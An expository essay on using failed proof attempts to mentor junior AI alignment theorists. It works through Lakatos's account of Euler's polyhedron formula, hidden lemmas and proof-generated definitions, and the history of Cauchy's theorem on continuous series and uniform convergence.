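# Failed proof attempts as feedback for junior AI alignment theorists

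## Why alignment theorists try to prove things, and what a mentor sees when they fail

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Alignment theory is the part that studies agents, goals and learning through definitions, arguments and proofs, mostly without experiments. A theorist might look for a theorem that shows when one machine has good grounds to trust another, or whether anything that reliably reaches its goals must contain a model of its surroundings.

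Proofs often fail, at least on the first try. A junior researcher writes down a claim that seems obviously right, starts on the proof, and gets stuck at some line. Sometimes the natural explanation is correct, and the researcher needs to get better at mathematics. Sometimes the proof stops at an assumption that nobody had stated, or at a word such as "goal" or "trust" that nobody had defined precisely, and the mentor can learn something about the subject as well as the student. A good part of a mentor's job is to work out which kind of failure it is.

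### Why experiments settle so little

Alex Altair, who leads a small research group called Dovetail, makes the theorists' case for working without experiments in *Agent foundations*. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that studies what agents are and how they behave in general. Researchers in the field want to understand powerful agents, but none existed when Altair wrote, and building some to see what happens would be the very accident they want to prevent. Altair argues that researchers already have the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the starting conditions of learning algorithms, but don't understand what follows from them. More data would not supply that understanding, just as it would not settle a mathematical question whose axioms already fix the answer. Altair compares this work to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, which probably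 owed nothing to experiments.

In a long reply beneath the essay, a reader outside AI safety rejects nearly all of this. The critic points out that humans and current AI models are both easy to study, and sees no reason to expect a theory of agency that has no bearing on either to work on the machines that matter. The critic also suspects a selection effect, because computation turned out to have a clean mathematical theory but many intuitive notions never got one, and nobody yet knows which kind "agent" is. Another reader answered with a list of concepts that came from thinking first, including information theory and Einstein's work on simultaneity. The critic replied that scientists kept those only after rigorously testing them against observation.

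The critic is at least right that as AI models take on longer tasks by themselves, it gets harder to claim there is nothing agent-like to study. This changes less than one might think for someone in the middle of a proof, though. An experiment on a language model can show that a theorem's assumptions don't hold for that model, but it will rarely show which line of the argument is wrong.

Newcomers to alignment theory can work for a few months and have little to show for it. Altair's *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes an early cohort of four fellows who put in about 1,000 hours between them. They wrote explainers, opinion pieces and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair blamed this partly on inexperience as a leader and partly on the kind of work. In a comparable empirical project, a team forms a hypothesis, trains a small model, runs the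 experiment, and often gets a coherent paper even if the result is surprising. A theorist whose proof fails gets nothing useful from weeks of effort unless somebody works out why it failed.

In place of data, theorists can use thought experiments and toy examples small enough to work through by hand. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay that grew out of conversations with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, recommends this approach. The theorist states a rule, looks for a case where it gives the wrong result, and revises it. Precision speeds this up because precise claims are easier to refute. A list of four numbers can refute the claim that a sorting method sorts n items in fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons, but it is hard to refute the claim that the method is "fast enough". The essay gives about three days on any single part of this cycle as the point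 to start worrying, which is quick feedback by the standards of most sciences. But theorists have to generate this feedback themselves, and a beginner cannot yet reliably tell a serious counterexample from a harmless one, though a mentor often can.

### Where newcomers learn the work

Much of this mentoring happens in short fellowships. MATS, which runs mainly in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with established researchers. In 2026 it had 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. One of its seven tracks is theory, which relies mainly on reasoning and proof. For this track, MATS looks for people willing to work patiently on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". Fellows commonly meet alone with their mentor for an hour each week. One mentor, whose fellows study when people can justifiably trust AI systems, expects an applicant's fit to be roughly philosophical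 skill times mathematical skill. In this mentor's view, a strong mathematician with no philosophical skill might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth having.

Dovetail works on a smaller scale. For its 2026 fellowship, it planned on four to six people and two to five meetings a week, with funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The fellowship lasted ten weeks and had to end by mid-August, and the organisers estimate that a newcomer needs about six weeks just to see how the concepts bear on the research problems. At Dovetail's talks in early 2026, Santiago Cifuentes presented an extension of a theorem by Richens and colleagues, who had proved that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. The extension covers agents that act partly at random and see only part of their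 environment. Much theory work consists of removing an assumption from a theorem and finding out whether the result can still be proved.

More such places are opening. Iliad (2026), which runs fellowships in applied mathematics for alignment, had a cohort from September to December and announced three more to start before the end of the year.

The oldest arrangement is one-to-one apprenticeship, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried and described in *The Apprentice Experiment*. Wentworth reasoned that experts don't notice many of their own skills and so can't explain them, but a student can pick them up by watching, trying and getting corrected, ideally every day. His apprentice, a business-school academic named Aysajan, practised on problems outside alignment because Wentworth thought alignment was too difficult to practise on. Wentworth later gave the experiment a mixed review.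 He wrote that the practice loop never properly got started, that assigning problems would have been better than leaving the choice open, and that about three people working full-time in one room get more done with the same amount of a mentor's attention.

A mentor can still misread a failure under any of these arrangements, because mentors in this field have also had little feedback on their own work. In the Dovetail retrospective, Altair admitted to three years of research without a result, and to losing track of the technical detail when four fellows had four separate projects.

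### The vocabulary of a proof

A conjecture is a precise claim, with stated assumptions and a stated conclusion, that someone believes but has not proved. "The product of two consecutive whole numbers is even" is a conjecture until somebody proves it. A proof is a chain of steps that ends at the conclusion, where each step follows from the assumptions or from earlier steps. A lemma is an intermediate claim used in a proof. In this example, the lemma is that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and the conjecture follows because an even number times any whole number is even. A counterexample is a case that refutes a claim, as 9 refutes the conjecture that every odd number above 1 is prime.

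Claims in alignment theory have the same logical form but involve more complicated objects. One example is the Matching Sampling Principle, which guides work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley. The obvious way to estimate a neural network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. According to the principle, for any network design and any degree of precision, there is a method that works from the network's internal mechanism and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. A counterexample would be one design and degree of precision for which no such method exists.

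An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a delivery robot picking a route. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers: say 10 for a parcel on time, 4 for a late one and 0 for a lost one. The robot does not know in advance what will happen, so theorists usually compare its actions by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

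EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a. Suppose the main road gives a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of arriving late, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A shortcut with a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of losing the parcel has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the shortcut. If a lost parcel counts as −10 instead of 0, the shortcut drops to 8 and the agent takes the main road.

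A formalism is the mathematical language and objects that a theorist chooses to represent an informal idea. The utility function is one formalism for "goal". Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, uses another, called a reward, which is a number that the agent receives at each step and adds up over time. The two are not quite interchangeable. Suppose the goal is for a lamp to light up infinitely often. A utility function can give 1 to every endless history in which that happens and 0 to all the others. A sum of rewards that shrink steadily with time cannot do this, because after enough steps the total is almost fixed, but the lamp could still either light up infinitely often or eventually stop. In its 2025 call for fellows, Dovetail listed a possible project on exactly when the two formalisms are compatible. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth describes this sort of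 translation, from a vague intuitive story to something precise enough to support a proof, as the hard step of theory. A theorist who translates the idea badly has already made a mistake before starting the proof.

### A failed proof in miniature

Suppose a student conjectures that x² ≥ x for every positive number x. The claim holds for 1, 2, 3 and 10, so the student sets out to prove it. Because x is positive, dividing both sides by x keeps the inequality the right way round, and all that remains to show is

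x ≥ 1.

The student is stuck there because the only given is that x > 0, which does not imply x ≥ 1.

The page is useful to a mentor because the line the student cannot justify is the missing assumption. To check that no cleverer proof could do without the assumption, the mentor tries a number that violates it. With x = 1/2, x² is 1/4, which is smaller than 1/2, so the conjecture is false as stated. It is true for every x ≥ 1, and reversing the student's division proves this corrected version. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called this kind of unstated assumption a hidden lemma.

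The mentor might also wonder how the student came to believe the claim. The test cases were all whole numbers, and every positive whole number is at least 1. If the student had whole numbers in mind all along, the conjecture was true, and the proof got stuck at that line because the word "number" was too loose. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao describing a similar process that professionals go through over years. They use a method to solve one toy case and then a few more, until someone notices that it relies on a property all those cases happened to share. Then they find counterexamples that lack the property, and must adapt the method or find another.

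The same essay contains a toy problem from alignment that shows the pattern. Two cameras watch a diamond, and an AI system predicts what they will show. The theorist wants a general rule for picking out, from the system's internal variables, the one that means the diamond is really there. Write d for "the diamond is there", and h₁ and h₂ for "someone has hacked camera 1" and "someone has hacked camera 2". Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked that camera:

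camera 1 = d OR h₁

camera 2 = d OR h₂

An intruder can hack both cameras, so their agreement isn't enough reason to believe them. A better rule might be to pick the variable that feeds into both cameras, which here is d. Anyone who tries to prove that this rule always works will get stuck showing that d is the only such variable. If a single hack h fools both cameras, each formula becomes d OR h. Swapping d and h then leaves the formulas unchanged, so no rule that uses only the formulas can distinguish the diamond from the hack. The rule depended on each camera having a separate hack. The essay then asks what structure the toy model has left out.

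A proof sometimes gets stuck even though the claim needs no further assumption. Suppose the student next tries to show that x² + 1 ≥ x for every positive x. The student reasons that the extra 1 can only help, so it would be enough to show x² ≥ x, and gets stuck again because that requires x ≥ 1. Adding x ≥ 1 as an assumption would be a mistake this time, because the original claim is true for every positive x. When x is at least 1, x² is at least x, and when x is below 1, the added 1 is already greater than x. The proof got stuck because the student had swapped the goal for a harder one that does need the assumption.

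The two stuck lines are identical on paper, but the mentor can tell them apart by testing the original claims, since x = 1/2 is a counterexample to the first but not the second. Alignment theorists often can't run that test, because they may not know where to look for a counterexample, or their definitions may be too unsettled for them to agree on what counts as one. A mentor who then claims to have found a hidden assumption is guessing, and that guess needs checking as much as the student's conjecture did.

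## Hidden assumptions and counterexamples: Lakatos's polyhedra

A long argument about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids, shows how to check a guess about a hidden assumption. A cube has 8 corners, or vertices (V), 12 edges (E) and 6 faces (F), so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square-based pyramid gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed this pattern in 1750 and tested it on prisms, pyramids and other solids. In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron. Within two years another mathematician had listed polyhedra for which V − E + F is not 2.

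Imre Lakatos wrote part of his Cambridge doctorate about this episode. He began publishing that work in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), the first of four articles that became a book after his death. The articles take the form of a conversation in an imaginary classroom. A teacher presents Cauchy's proof, pupils named after Greek letters criticize it, and the footnotes report which real mathematicians held each view.

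### Cauchy's proof

If the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but only the number of faces changes, falling by one. So if V − E + F (vertices minus edges plus faces) was 2, it is now 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.

The next step is to draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and cuts one face into two, so V − E + F stays the same. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

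The final step removes the triangles one at a time. Removing a triangle with one side on the outer boundary takes away one edge and one face. Removing a triangle with two sides on the boundary takes away two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither removal changes the total. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total must have been 1 for the flat network and 2 for the polyhedron.

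The teacher in the dialogue does not promise that any of this is right. By "proof" the teacher means a thought experiment that suggests "a decomposition of the original conjecture into subconjectures or lemmas". Cauchy's proof depends on three lemmas: that every polyhedron can be flattened once a face is removed, that every new diagonal creates exactly one new face, and that removing a triangle always follows one of the two patterns. One pupil complains that the class began with one conjecture and now has three, but the split is useful because someone with no idea where to look for a polyhedron that violates the formula can still ask whether every polyhedron can be flattened.

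A fourth claim is easy to miss because nobody writes it down. Currie (1979) points out in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* that anyone who offers an informal proof is also guessing that the lemmas together imply the conclusion.

### Breaking a step and breaking the formula

A pupil called Gamma objects to the step that removes triangles. Removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's flat network takes away one face but no edges or vertices, so V − E + F drops from 1 to 0. This refutes the lemma that removing a triangle leaves V − E + F unchanged, but the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls a case that refutes a lemma a local counterexample, whether or not it also refutes the conjecture. Gamma's example is only local, so the proof has a fault but the conjecture may still be true.

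The teacher repairs the lemma by restricting it to *boundary* triangles. Gamma then finds an order for removing the cube's ten triangles in which the eighth is on the boundary, but removing it takes away two edges and no vertex. The two remaining triangles no longer touch, and they give 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 when the total should be 1. The teacher then claims only that *some* order of removal keeps the total fixed. Another pupil, Kappa, observes that this no longer tells anyone what to do. The prover could originally take the triangles in any order, but now has to find a special order without knowing whether one exists. Lakatos dates the first proof that such an order exists to 1941, 130 years after Cauchy.

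Nested cubes are a global counterexample, meaning that they refute the conjecture itself. The solid is the space between a large cube and a smaller one inside it that doesn't touch it. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4. Simon Lhuilier published this example in 1812–13, after noticing crystals in a friend's collection that had other crystals inside them. It is also a local counterexample, because the stretching step of the proof fails: cutting a face out of either cube leaves the other as a closed box, which cannot be stretched flat.

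The strangest case is a cylinder, like a tin can. It has three faces (top, bottom and side), two edges (the circles) and no vertices, so V − E + F = 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. The definitions the class has agreed on by then don't require a polyhedron to have flat faces or straight edges, so they don't exclude the cylinder, and the proof itself bends both faces and edges.

The formula fails for the cylinder, yet the cylinder violates none of the proof's stated lemmas. Once the bottom is removed, the rest stretches flat as a disc inside a ring. The next lemma requires every diagonal to cut a face in two. A diagonal joins two vertices, and the cylinder has no vertices, so it has no diagonals and the lemma is vacuously true. The lemma about removing triangles is also vacuously true, because there are no triangles to remove.

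If the lemmas implied the conclusion, any polyhedron with the wrong total would violate at least one of them. The cylinder has the wrong total but violates none, so the proof must also depend on a hidden lemma.

Alpha, until then the keenest critic, now insists that everyone had understood the missing conditions all along: the flattened surface must stay in one piece whichever face one removes, and each face must have at least one diagonal. The cylinder fails the first condition, because removing its side leaves two loose discs. Gamma replies that Alpha could not even have imagined these conditions failing before the cylinder came up. Alpha's wording of the second condition supports Gamma, because a triangle has no diagonals and the condition would therefore exclude every pyramid. Gamma corrects it to say that diagonals must be able to cut every non-triangular face into triangles. Even after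 a counterexample has shown that an assumption is missing, the first attempt to write it down can be wrong.

The number 1/2 was a different type of counterexample in each of the student's two failed proofs. In the attempt to prove x² ≥ x, it refuted both the line where the student got stuck and the conjecture itself, as the nested cubes do. In the attempt to prove x² + 1 ≥ x, it refuted only the intermediate step, like the triangle from the middle of the cube.

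### What people do with the bad news

Gamma's first reaction to the nested cubes is surrender. Gamma argues that one counterexample refutes a claim about all polyhedra as surely as ten do, so the class should drop the conjecture, forget the proof and try something completely different. The logic is sound, but Gamma learns only that the conjecture is false. The formula still works for cubes, prisms and pyramids, presumably for some reason, and the discarded proof is the best available clue to it.

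Delta rejects the nested cubes as a counterexample, saying that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so they are two polyhedra, each of which obeys the formula. Alpha answers with two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, which form a single surface and give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Alpha produces a picture frame with mitred corners, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Delta then requires that through any point in space there must be a plane that cuts the polyhedron in just one polygon, which isn't true of points in the frame's hole. To exclude the cylinder, Delta requires every edge to have two ends.

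Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The sentence "all polyhedra satisfy V − E + F = 2" stays the same, but it applies to fewer things each time. Alpha suggests that Delta simply define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which the mathematician Baltzer had suggested in 1860.

Redefining a term isn't always cheating. Topologists treated polyhedra as surfaces, and George Pólya, whose work on mathematical discovery Lakatos admired, handled the cylinder much as Delta does, by requiring edges to end in corners. People often find out what they meant by a word only when somebody shows them an awkward case. Delta's mistake is to choose each definition in response to the latest counterexample without looking at the proof. Delta's rules therefore become increasingly peculiar, and Delta never notices that the proof fails at the same step for the nested cubes and the picture frame.

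Beta is more honest and accepts that the counterexamples are real. Using a method called exception-barring, Beta proposes that the formula holds for all polyhedra except those with cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". The teacher asks how Beta can know that this list of exceptions is complete. Lhuilier and his editor apparently thought theirs was, but they had missed the joined pyramids, which another mathematician found twenty years later.

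Beta then retreats much further, to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. Beta has at least noticed that nearly all the polyhedra people had tested were convex, much as the student had tested only whole numbers. But convexity plays no part in Cauchy's argument. His proof also works on an L-shaped block, which isn't convex (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). So Beta has excluded many good cases for the sake of safety, and even the safety is doubtful because, as Gamma points out, the cylinder is convex.

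Rho responds differently, with what Lakatos calls monster-adjustment. Gluing a small cube onto the middle of a larger cube's top face makes a polyhedron with 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Rho says the others missed four hidden edges, which run from the bottom corners of the small cube to the top corners of the large one and divide the ring-shaped face around the small cube into four. With these edges and faces counted, the sum is 16 − 28 + 14 = 2. The mathematician Matthiessen argued this way in earnest in 1863, and also used hidden edges and faces to explain away tunnels and cavities.

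Rho is partly right, since the ring-shaped face causes the trouble and cutting it up restores the total. But if the rule is to add edges until the total is 2, no polyhedron will ever count against the formula.

### Writing the broken step into the theorem

The nested cubes fail at the proof's flattening step, so the teacher makes that step a condition of the conjecture, a method called lemma-incorporation. A polyhedron is "simple" if, after it loses a face, the rest can be stretched flat. The improved conjecture is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron. The picture frame and the joined pyramids are not simple either, so this one condition rules out cases for which Delta needed several definitions and Beta needed a list of exceptions.

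The cube with a smaller cube on top is still a problem. It flattens, but the proof fails at the next step because a diagonal from the inner square to the outer one adds an edge to the ring-shaped face without dividing it. Beta suggests allowing only triangular faces, which would exclude the ordinary cube. The teacher reads the proof more closely and finds that it requires only that a diagonal always cuts a face in two. Such faces are called "simply connected", and the revised theorem is that every simple polyhedron with simply connected faces satisfies V − E + F = 2.

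Currie puts the change into logical notation. Let P(x) mean that x is a polyhedron, Q(x) that x satisfies the formula, and P′(x) that x meets the conditions used in the proof. The conjecture

∀x (P(x) → Q(x))

becomes the theorem

∀x (P′(x) → Q(x)).

The conclusion stays the same, and P′ comes from the failed proof. "Simple" is what Lakatos calls a proof-generated concept, a definition people adopt because a proof they value requires it.

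Not every refuted lemma should become a condition of the theorem. If the teacher had made the original lemma about removing triangles a condition, the theorem would have applied only to the tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, because no other polyhedron has a flattened network without inner triangles. Gamma's counterexample, a triangle taken from the middle of the cube's flattened network, refuted that lemma but not the formula, so the right response was to look for a better lemma or a better proof.

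Lemma-incorporation also does not guarantee that the list of conditions is complete. Alpha thinks it does until Gamma brings back the cylinder, which is simple and has simply connected faces under the wording the class has agreed on.

In Lakatos's final version, the method of proofs and refutations, a researcher tries to prove a conjecture and refute it at the same time, lists the proof's lemmas, and looks for counterexamples to each lemma as well as to the conjecture. If a case refutes the conjecture, the researcher finds the lemma it violates, identifying a hidden one if necessary, and makes that lemma a condition of the conjecture. If a case refutes only a lemma, the researcher replaces the lemma. Lakatos credits the central rule to Philipp Seidel, who in 1847 reexamined a different proof by Cauchy and found in it the condition now known as uniform convergence.

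The pupils find a loophole in the search for a hidden lemma. If any lemma that the cylinder violates will do, the class could add the condition that a polyhedron must have at least 17 edges. The cylinder has two, so it would no longer be a counterexample. But the conjecture would also no longer cover the cube or any other polyhedron with fewer than 17 edges, even though the condition has nothing to do with rubber sheets or triangles. Lambda, the pupil who states the rules, therefore insists that the new lemma must come from the thought experiment.

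A mentor who tells a student "you were assuming that the agent never changes its goal" should be able to point to the line of the proof that uses this assumption. Otherwise the mentor may only have found a condition that happens to exclude the counterexample.

### What the conditions leave out

Each new condition makes the theorem safer but limits it to fewer polyhedra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the end point of this process, the tautology that all polyhedra that satisfy the formula satisfy the formula.

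A cube with a square hole drilled through it shows that the loss can occur well before then. It violates both conditions, because its tunnel prevents it from being flattened and its front and back faces are ring-shaped. Yet it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The theorem is still correct, since it doesn't cover drilled cubes, but its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A student who took them for the real reason the formula holds would be mistaken.

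A pupil called Zeta thinks the class has been asking the wrong question. It first wanted to know how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron, but got attached to the number 2 because the first examples all gave it. Currie makes this a separate instruction, which is to look at the cases that violate both the conjecture and a lemma, work out which property they lack, and try to state a more general conjecture that includes them, perhaps with a new quantity that is zero in the original cases.

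This works nicely for most of the examples so far. Let t be the number of tunnels, r the number of ring-shaped faces and c the number of closed cavities. Then

V − E + F = 2 − 2t + r + 2c.

| Polyhedron | V − E + F | t | r | c | 2 − 2t + r + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nested cubes | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
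| Small cube on a large cube | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Drilled cube | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The general rule explains the drilled cube, whose tunnel subtracts 2 and whose two ring-shaped faces together add 2. Delta had called several of these shapes monsters and Beta had called them exceptions, but they are the data needed to find that rule.

The cylinder and the joined pyramids still don't fit, but this may not matter, since someone determined to be difficult can always stretch a word further. Currie imagines a critic who demands to know how many faces a continuous function has. He doubts that any general criterion separates useful stretching of a concept from the merely annoying kind. His best suggestion is that useful stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which he admits is hardly a satisfactory answer. In practice, whoever is looking at the counterexample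 has to use a good deal of judgement.

Deciding when to stop looking for hidden lemmas is a similar problem. The pupils agree to stop at lemmas that are trivially true, but the assumptions that the cylinder violates had also seemed trivially true. Alpha complains that the theorems will get longer and clumsier forever. Lakatos notes that by 1962 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* took 45 lines to define an ordinary polyhedron.

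### Whether mathematics really grows this way

The classroom dialogue makes the history look more orderly than it was. Delta bars monsters before Beta starts listing exceptions, but the footnotes date Lhuilier's exceptions to 1812–13 and the papers behind many of Delta's arguments to 1890, more than forty years after Seidel stated the better method. The pupils also question all three of Cauchy's lemmas almost as soon as they hear them. Lakatos remarks that the class is "a rather advanced one", since these doubts did not occur to Cauchy or to many other excellent mathematicians of the time.

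Lakatos openly called the dialogue "rationally reconstructed" history and left the real history to the footnotes. He also enjoyed provoking people. In one footnote he admits that a pupil's historical claim is false and adds that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". Elsewhere a pupil quotes a passage from Galileo that Lakatos says he was unable to trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he made it up. Much of the criticism of him was about whether reconstructed history is history at all, and Currie names Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan among those who thought he was claiming a licence to invent history.

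Currie thinks this misreads Lakatos, but that Lakatos is to blame for the misreading. Lakatos sets out rules for improving conjectures and argues that mathematicians have used them. The rules are easiest to explain from the simplest case to the hardest, and unsurprisingly, events didn't happen in that order. Currie thinks Lakatos should have defended the rules more on their merits and less on their agreement with history. That seems right for anyone who wants to use the method. The cylinder shows that Cauchy's stated lemmas don't imply his conclusion, regardless of when someone first thought of it.

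Doubts about the method's scope are harder to answer, because a sound method can still apply to only a small part of mathematics. Lakatos dates the method of proofs and refutations to the 1840s, and Currie asks how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed without it, a question the book leaves open. The logician Solomon Feferman criticises Lakatos's account in much of the second half of *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics* (online 2023). He also defends formal logic as a way to analyse the underlying structure of mathematics, then looks for a way to combine the two approaches.

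The critics have a strong case, at least on formal logic. Lakatos wrote that inside a fully formalised theory there is nothing to do except check proofs mechanically or hope for a lucky insight. Currie replies that it was a major achievement to show that a definite procedure can decide whether a supposed proof is valid, and that people can investigate formal systems with the methods Lakatos recommends for polyhedra.

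Lakatos's defenders can give up that point and keep the rest. Aberdein and Ashton (2023), in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, accept that logic is necessary for understanding how mathematicians work but argue that it isn't sufficient. They cite Lakatos's study of the polyhedra as a well-known and influential analysis of an argument in which most of the concepts were redefined along the way. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue also concedes that a proof in a mature theory may simply establish the original conjecture, and that trying to prove a claim changes it mainly in young, growing theories.

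Currie says that a young theory has no agreed axioms, so researchers have to find their premises as they go. When somebody produces a counterexample, it may be unclear whether it is even the kind of object the theory covers, because nobody has said exactly what the theory is about. This is a fair description of alignment theory, whose researchers still argue over what counts as an agent. If Lakatos's account fits only the early, unsettled parts of mathematics, that is a serious limitation for a philosophy of mathematics, but a much smaller one for a mentor in alignment theory.

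## Definitions that come out of failed proofs

Lakatos called the definition of a "simple" polyhedron proof-generated, but he never stated exactly what he meant. Appearing in a proof can't be enough, because nearly every mathematical definition does. In *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, Werndl (2009) concludes from Lakatos's examples that a definition is proof-generated if mathematicians need it to prove a specific conjecture they regard as valuable.

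One of Lakatos's examples is Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set, which picks out the sets that have a well-defined length, area or volume. The mathematician Paul Halmos admitted that the definition looks complicated, but wrote that its greatest justification was its complete success in proving one theorem. Lakatos concluded that it didn't matter whether anyone found the definition intuitive.

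His best-known example after the polyhedra comes from calculus, and it also begins with a proof by Cauchy.

### Cauchy's theorem about infinite sums

A function is continuous if small enough changes in its input change its output by as little as one likes, so its graph has no jumps. A series is a sum of infinitely many terms, which can be functions of x. It converges if its running totals get and stay as close as one likes to some fixed number. In his 1821 textbook, the *Cours d'Analyse*, Cauchy stated that if every term is continuous and the series converges, then its sum is continuous.

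Write s(x) for the whole sum, sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms, and rₙ(x) for the remainder, s(x) − sₙ(x). Moving from x to a nearby point x + h changes the sum by

s(x + h) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + h) − rₙ(x),

so the size of the change satisfies

|s(x + h) − s(x)| ≤ |sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)| + |rₙ(x + h)| + |rₙ(x)|.

Cauchy argued that all three terms on the right become as small as one likes. The change in sₙ shrinks with h, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The two remainders shrink as n grows, because the series converges at both points.

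The choices of n and h depend on each other. How small h must be depends on n, since sₙ may get steeper as it takes in more terms. But how large n must be depends on h, since the series may converge more slowly at x + h than at x. Unless one n works for every nearby point, the prover may have to keep adjusting one and then the other forever.

A series of continuous functions can have a discontinuous sum. Take the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … for x from 0 to 1. Its first n terms add up to sₙ(x) = xⁿ. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks towards 0 for any x below 1, but 1ⁿ is always 1. The sum of the series is therefore 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it jumps to 1.

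| x | Smallest n for which xⁿ is below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 |

Suppose someone tries to prove that the sum is continuous at x = 1, and wants each of the three terms to be below 0.1. The remainder at 1 is already 0. At the nearby point 0.99, the remainder drops below 0.1 once n = 230, but s₂₃₀ changes by about 0.90 between 0.99 and 1. Moving the point to 0.99955 cuts that change to just under 0.1, but with n still at 230 the remainder there is 0.90. It doesn't drop below 0.1 until n = 5,116, and by then sₙ again changes by about 0.90 between the point and 1. No choice of n and x < 1 gets all three terms below 0.1, because the change in sₙ is 1 − xⁿ and the remainder has size xⁿ, which add up to 1.

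### Naming what was missing

Ordinary convergence, which mathematicians now call pointwise convergence, allows a different cut-off at each x:

for every ε > 0 and every x, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n > N.

Uniform convergence requires a shared one:

for every ε > 0, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n > N and every x.

The words are almost the same, but in the uniform version the prover has to pick N before knowing x.

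With this condition, the proof works. Given a target ε, we can choose an n for which the remainder is below ε/3 at every point. Now that n is fixed, sₙ is a single continuous function, so there is some distance within which it changes by less than ε/3. The three terms then add up to less than ε.

Lakatos tells this story in *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (online 2015), an appendix to the book version of his dialogue. There he adds a stage to his method: looking for the same concept in the proofs of other theorems. Uniform convergence passes this check easily. For instance, it justifies integrating a series of continuous functions term by term over a finite interval.

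This proof needs uniform convergence, but a series can have a continuous sum without it. The series with running totals xⁿ(1 − xⁿ) converges to 0 at every x from 0 to 1, so its sum is continuous. But each running total reaches 1/4 where xⁿ = 1/2, so the convergence isn't uniform. Like the drilled cube, this series satisfies the theorem's conclusion without meeting its conditions.

### What Abel and Seidel did

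Niels Henrik Abel objected to Cauchy's theorem in 1826, in a footnote to a paper on the binomial theorem. Sørensen (2010), in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel*, translates his complaint as being that the theorem "suffers exceptions". Abel's example was

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Between −π and π this adds up to x/2, a straight line that rises towards π/2. Just past π the sum jumps down to about −π/2, and the same jump recurs at every odd multiple of π.

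Sørensen finds it curious that Abel wrote of an exception rather than a counterexample, and doubts that the word choice was accidental. Abel then offered a narrower theorem in place of Cauchy's, covering series of the form v₀(x) + v₁(x)α + v₂(x)α² + …, where each v is a continuous function of x. He claimed that if such a series converges for some positive α, then its sum is a continuous function of x for any smaller positive α.

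Abel's proof has the same gap as Cauchy's. At each x, Abel takes the largest of certain sums of leftover terms, then assumes that a single cut-off will work for x and its neighbours. Sørensen points out that nothing in the argument guarantees this.

With the modern idea of a function, the theorem is false. Let vₙ(x) be 0 except for a narrow triangular spike of height 2ⁿ between x = 1/(n + 1) and x = 1/n. When α = 1, at most one term is nonzero at each x, so the series converges. When α = ½, every spike has height 1. There are spikes arbitrarily close to x = 0, where the sum is 0, so the sum is not continuous there. Ludvig Sylow, who helped edit Abel's collected works, noticed that the argument becomes sound if a single number bounds all the terms at all nearby points. Abel had restricted the theorem to cases that looked safer, as Beta did with convex polyhedra, without finding the faulty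 step.

In his 1847 paper *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen*, Seidel examined Cauchy's proof. Dirichlet had shown that Fourier series, which add up continuous sines and cosines, converge even when they represent functions with jumps. Seidel reasoned that Cauchy's theorem could not be true in general, so its proof had to contain a hidden assumption. He wrote that the assumption is not hard to find once one is sure of this.

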